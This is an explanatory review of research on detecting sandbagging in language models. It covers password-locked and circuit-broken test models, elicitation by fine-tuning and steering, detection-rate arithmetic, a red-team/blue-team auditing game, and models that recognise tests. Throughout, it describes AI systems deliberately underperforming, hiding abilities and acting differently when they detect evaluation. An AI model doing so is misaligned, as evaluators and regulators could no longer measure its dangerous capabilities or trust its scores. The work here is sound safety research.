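### Password-locked models

Most controls of this kind derive from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). A password-locked model does well on a task when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Researchers use the password to confirm that the model has the ability, then see how much of it they can recover without the password.

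Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on writing code, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explaining bugs in code, and a small artificial task. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers. When the task required a long answer, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model less to learn from. Training on one group of locked problems usually unlocked other groups too, even when each had its own password.

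Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers did better than that model but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which requires someone who can recognise a correct answer, even if nobody can write one. It recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there was rarely a correct solution to reward.

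These failures matter for dangerous capabilities because a model's hidden ability might exceed that of the people writing the examples. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ryd and colleagues (2026) later recovered almost all of the hidden performance with help from a weaker model. They first trained locked models on the weaker model's worked answers, then used reinforcement learning with the weaker model as the judge.

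### The Elicitation Game and later comparisons

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, which are more heavily protected by an additional technique that disrupts the model's processing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

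Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that works on some models. It sets a few internal signals to the values they have when the model answers honestly. On 11 password-locked models of their own, this closed between 94% and 101% of the gap between hidden and normal performance. On three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. It failed on circuit-broken models.

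The method needs examples of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues obtained these from the password-locked models by using the password. Testers of a real model would have to find some other situation in which it shows the ability, and they may not be able to.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for fine-tuning. The study used both kinds of control from *The Elicitation Game*, each built from both a base Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives the accuracy each method recovered.

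| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| New method, which adjusts selected parts of the model | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Fine-tuning did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt on the password-locked models, but more than twice as well on the circuit-broken base model. This suggests that testers who rely on one method will miss some abilities that another would find. It does not show that the earlier recommendation was wrong, because the studies may have fine-tuned in different ways.

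Testers can also miss an ability by running the right method only once. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues prompted a model to underperform, then fine-tuned it on correct answers from a benchmark covering many subjects. Its accuracy on a separate set of science questions averaged 77% over five runs, with a reported spread of 32 points. A team that trained the model only once might have got a low-scoring run and concluded that the model lacked the ability.

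### From performance recovered to a detection rate

Most of these studies report how much of a model's hidden performance a method recovers, rather than the detection rate, which counts the models in which the search succeeds. Suppose a model normally scores 20, scores 70 with its password, and the capability threshold is 60. Testers would find the dangerous capability with a method that recovers 94% of the gap, which raises the score to 67, but would miss it with one that recovers 44%, which raises the score to 42.

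Estimating the detection rate also takes many controls. If testers find the ability in all 11 models, the true rate could still be as low as 76%. To show it is above 90%, they need 29 successes in 29 controls, for the same reason that they need 29 failures to rule out a 10% success rate. The controls also have to differ from one another. Eleven models that researchers locked in the same way provide less evidence than 11 unrelated ones, because a method that unlocks one will probably unlock the rest.

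### A test in which the testers did not know the answer

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions of a real assessment. The researchers, who included staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. Some of the models had harmless quirks, such as switching between languages. The other team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

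The testers first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three ordinary models of sandbagging, and the only model they were confident was fit for release was in fact sandbagging.

The testers then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. A single correct worked answer brought out the full performance of the sandbagging model they had trusted. They judged two of the five models correctly this time. The other sandbagging model also responded to a single worked answer, but nobody found this out until after the game because the testers had run out of time to try it.

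Training therefore recovered the hidden abilities of both models, but with only two models, the true detection rate could be as low as 22%. Taylor and colleagues declined to estimate a rate. The testers' verdicts were much worse than the method's results, which suggests that a control study should test the whole procedure, including its deadline and the people who interpret the scores.

Training also caused false alarms. One ordinary model gained ten points on difficult science questions after training on a single example. One of the sandbagging models gained about 35 points on a hacking test, although its password raised its score by only 13, so training did more than restore the hidden ability. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that heavy fine-tuning may give a model new abilities, while light elicitation may miss sandbagging.

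An assessor doesn't always need to know what caused the higher score. If attackers could train the model in the same way, as they can when its weights are public, the assessor should use the higher score. If users can only send prompts to the developer's servers, that score might overstate what they could get from the model. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, because this worked better than trying to detect it.

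### Whether the rate carries over to real models

A detection rate measured on controls applies to a real model only if its hidden abilities are about as hard to find as the controls'. Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons they might be harder to find. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas a real model's failure to show an ability might depend on its situation in complicated ways. The researchers also trained the strong behaviour into the controls shortly before hiding it, so it may be unusually easy to bring back. When they locked small models from the start of training, recovering the ability took two to four times as much data. All of these controls hide something that a prompt could bring out, so they don't measure how much testers miss by leaving out a useful tool.

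Capabilities may be harder to elicit from other controls than from most real models. Finke and colleagues built a model that finds security flaws and trained it to resist known recovery methods. Repeated prompting or a little further training had recovered the capability in older controls for the same task. Neither worked on the new model, which returned to normal under one kind of training only after several times the standard amount. Its designers knew which methods the testers would use, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces similar resistance.

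Suppose a procedure finds the ability in 95% of ordinary controls and 20% of resistant ones. An average of the two rates would be misleading, because researchers could raise or lower it by changing the mix of controls. A regulator should ask for each rate separately and use the one that fits the suspicion. The rate for resistant controls is more relevant if the worry is that a developer hid the ability on purpose. If the worry is an accident of training, the rate for a range of ordinary controls is a better guide, though still an uncertain one.

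A control can also be uninformative because its makers damaged it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers can no longer learn much about capable, naturally trained models from one that has lost its general abilities. Researchers therefore have to confirm that the hidden ability survived. Otherwise, they may count it as a miss when elicitation fails to recover an ability the model no longer has.

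### Models that recognise tests

A real model might underperform because it has recognised a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's earlier ones.

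Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. There is some evidence that they do think about it unprompted. In tests by Apollo Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it, because models do not always write down what influences their answers.

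There is also evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite work by Anthropic from 2025 and 2026 in which changing a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its safety-relevant behaviour. These results are a reason to take the problem seriously, but they aren't evidence that the model was hiding a dangerous capability.

The effect on the detection rate could be large. Suppose a procedure finds the ability in 80% of controls, but half of the real models with the ability would recognise the test and defeat the procedure. The detection rate for real models is then 40%. If the assessor starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 20%, rather than the 8% implied by an 80% detection rate. If only one real model in ten would defeat the procedure, the detection rate is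 72% and the chance falls to about 11%. Controls that hide an ability behind a password can't show which case is closer to the truth.

Controls that respond to signs of a test are more relevant. Le and colleagues used rewards to train models to answer wrongly when something in the prompt suggested an evaluation. Their steering method recovered between 95% and 101% of the performance gap. The method used examples of honest behaviour from prompts without those signs, and testers of a real model might be able to write similar prompts. But these models had learned to respond to one kind of cue, and a real model might rely on cues that testers haven't noticed.

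### Whether "it may be sandbagging" can be tested

If fine-tuning brings out nothing, an assessor can still say that the model resisted it, but Popper asked scientists not to rescue their theories in this way. The suspicion becomes testable when the assessor says what would reveal the ability. For example, the assessor might claim that the model is hiding an ability to write exploits and that training on correct examples would bring it out. The developer has to use good examples and repeat the training, because otherwise poor training could explain a lack of improvement. If the score still doesn't rise, the claim is false. The result also makes sandbagging in general less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the training would reveal it. If the assessor puts the chance of sandbagging at 10% and the training would reveal 80% of cases, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would reveal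 only 40%, the chance falls to about 6%.

Testers can also compare a model with smaller models in the same family. If scores rise steadily with size and the largest model fits the trend, sandbagging by that model alone is less likely, because it would usually lower the score below the trend. The check is weaker if the smaller models sandbag too, or if a new ability appears suddenly at the largest size. It can also produce false alarms. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, one ordinary model was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size and found its mistakes suspicious.

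An assessor can also check whether a model's abilities are oddly uneven. A model that finds and repairs difficult software flaws but fails at the simplest exploits deserves further investigation, though the gap may have an innocent cause, such as the developer removing dangerous material from the training data. Consistent abilities are mildly reassuring, but a model could also appear consistent by underperforming on everything.

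An assessor could also compare a model's scores on two tests of the same skill, one that models usually recognise as a test and one that they usually mistake for real use. EvalDetectBench measures how easily models recognise particular benchmarks, so it could be used to choose the pair. A model that sandbags when it recognises a test should do worse on the recognisable one, so matching scores would make this kind of sandbagging less likely. The tests have to be equally difficult, which the assessor could check on older models, and the comparison fails if the model recognises both.

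A model that passed all these checks could still be hiding a dangerous capability, but only if it also resists training, fits the trend for its size, has an ordinary profile and treats both kinds of test alike. That possibility applies equally to every model, so it gives no reason to restrict this one. Evidence that would justify a restriction includes a record of unexplained changes to the training data, written reasoning in which the model discusses failing on purpose, or a large gain after a single example.

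A regulator could build this into the rebuttal standard by choosing, before testing begins, the controls and the detection rate that the developer's procedure must reach on them. If the procedure reached that rate and then found nothing in the new model, an assessor could raise sandbagging again only with new evidence about that model or a new kind of control that the procedure misses. Researchers will probably keep building harder controls, so a procedure that qualifies this year may not qualify next year.
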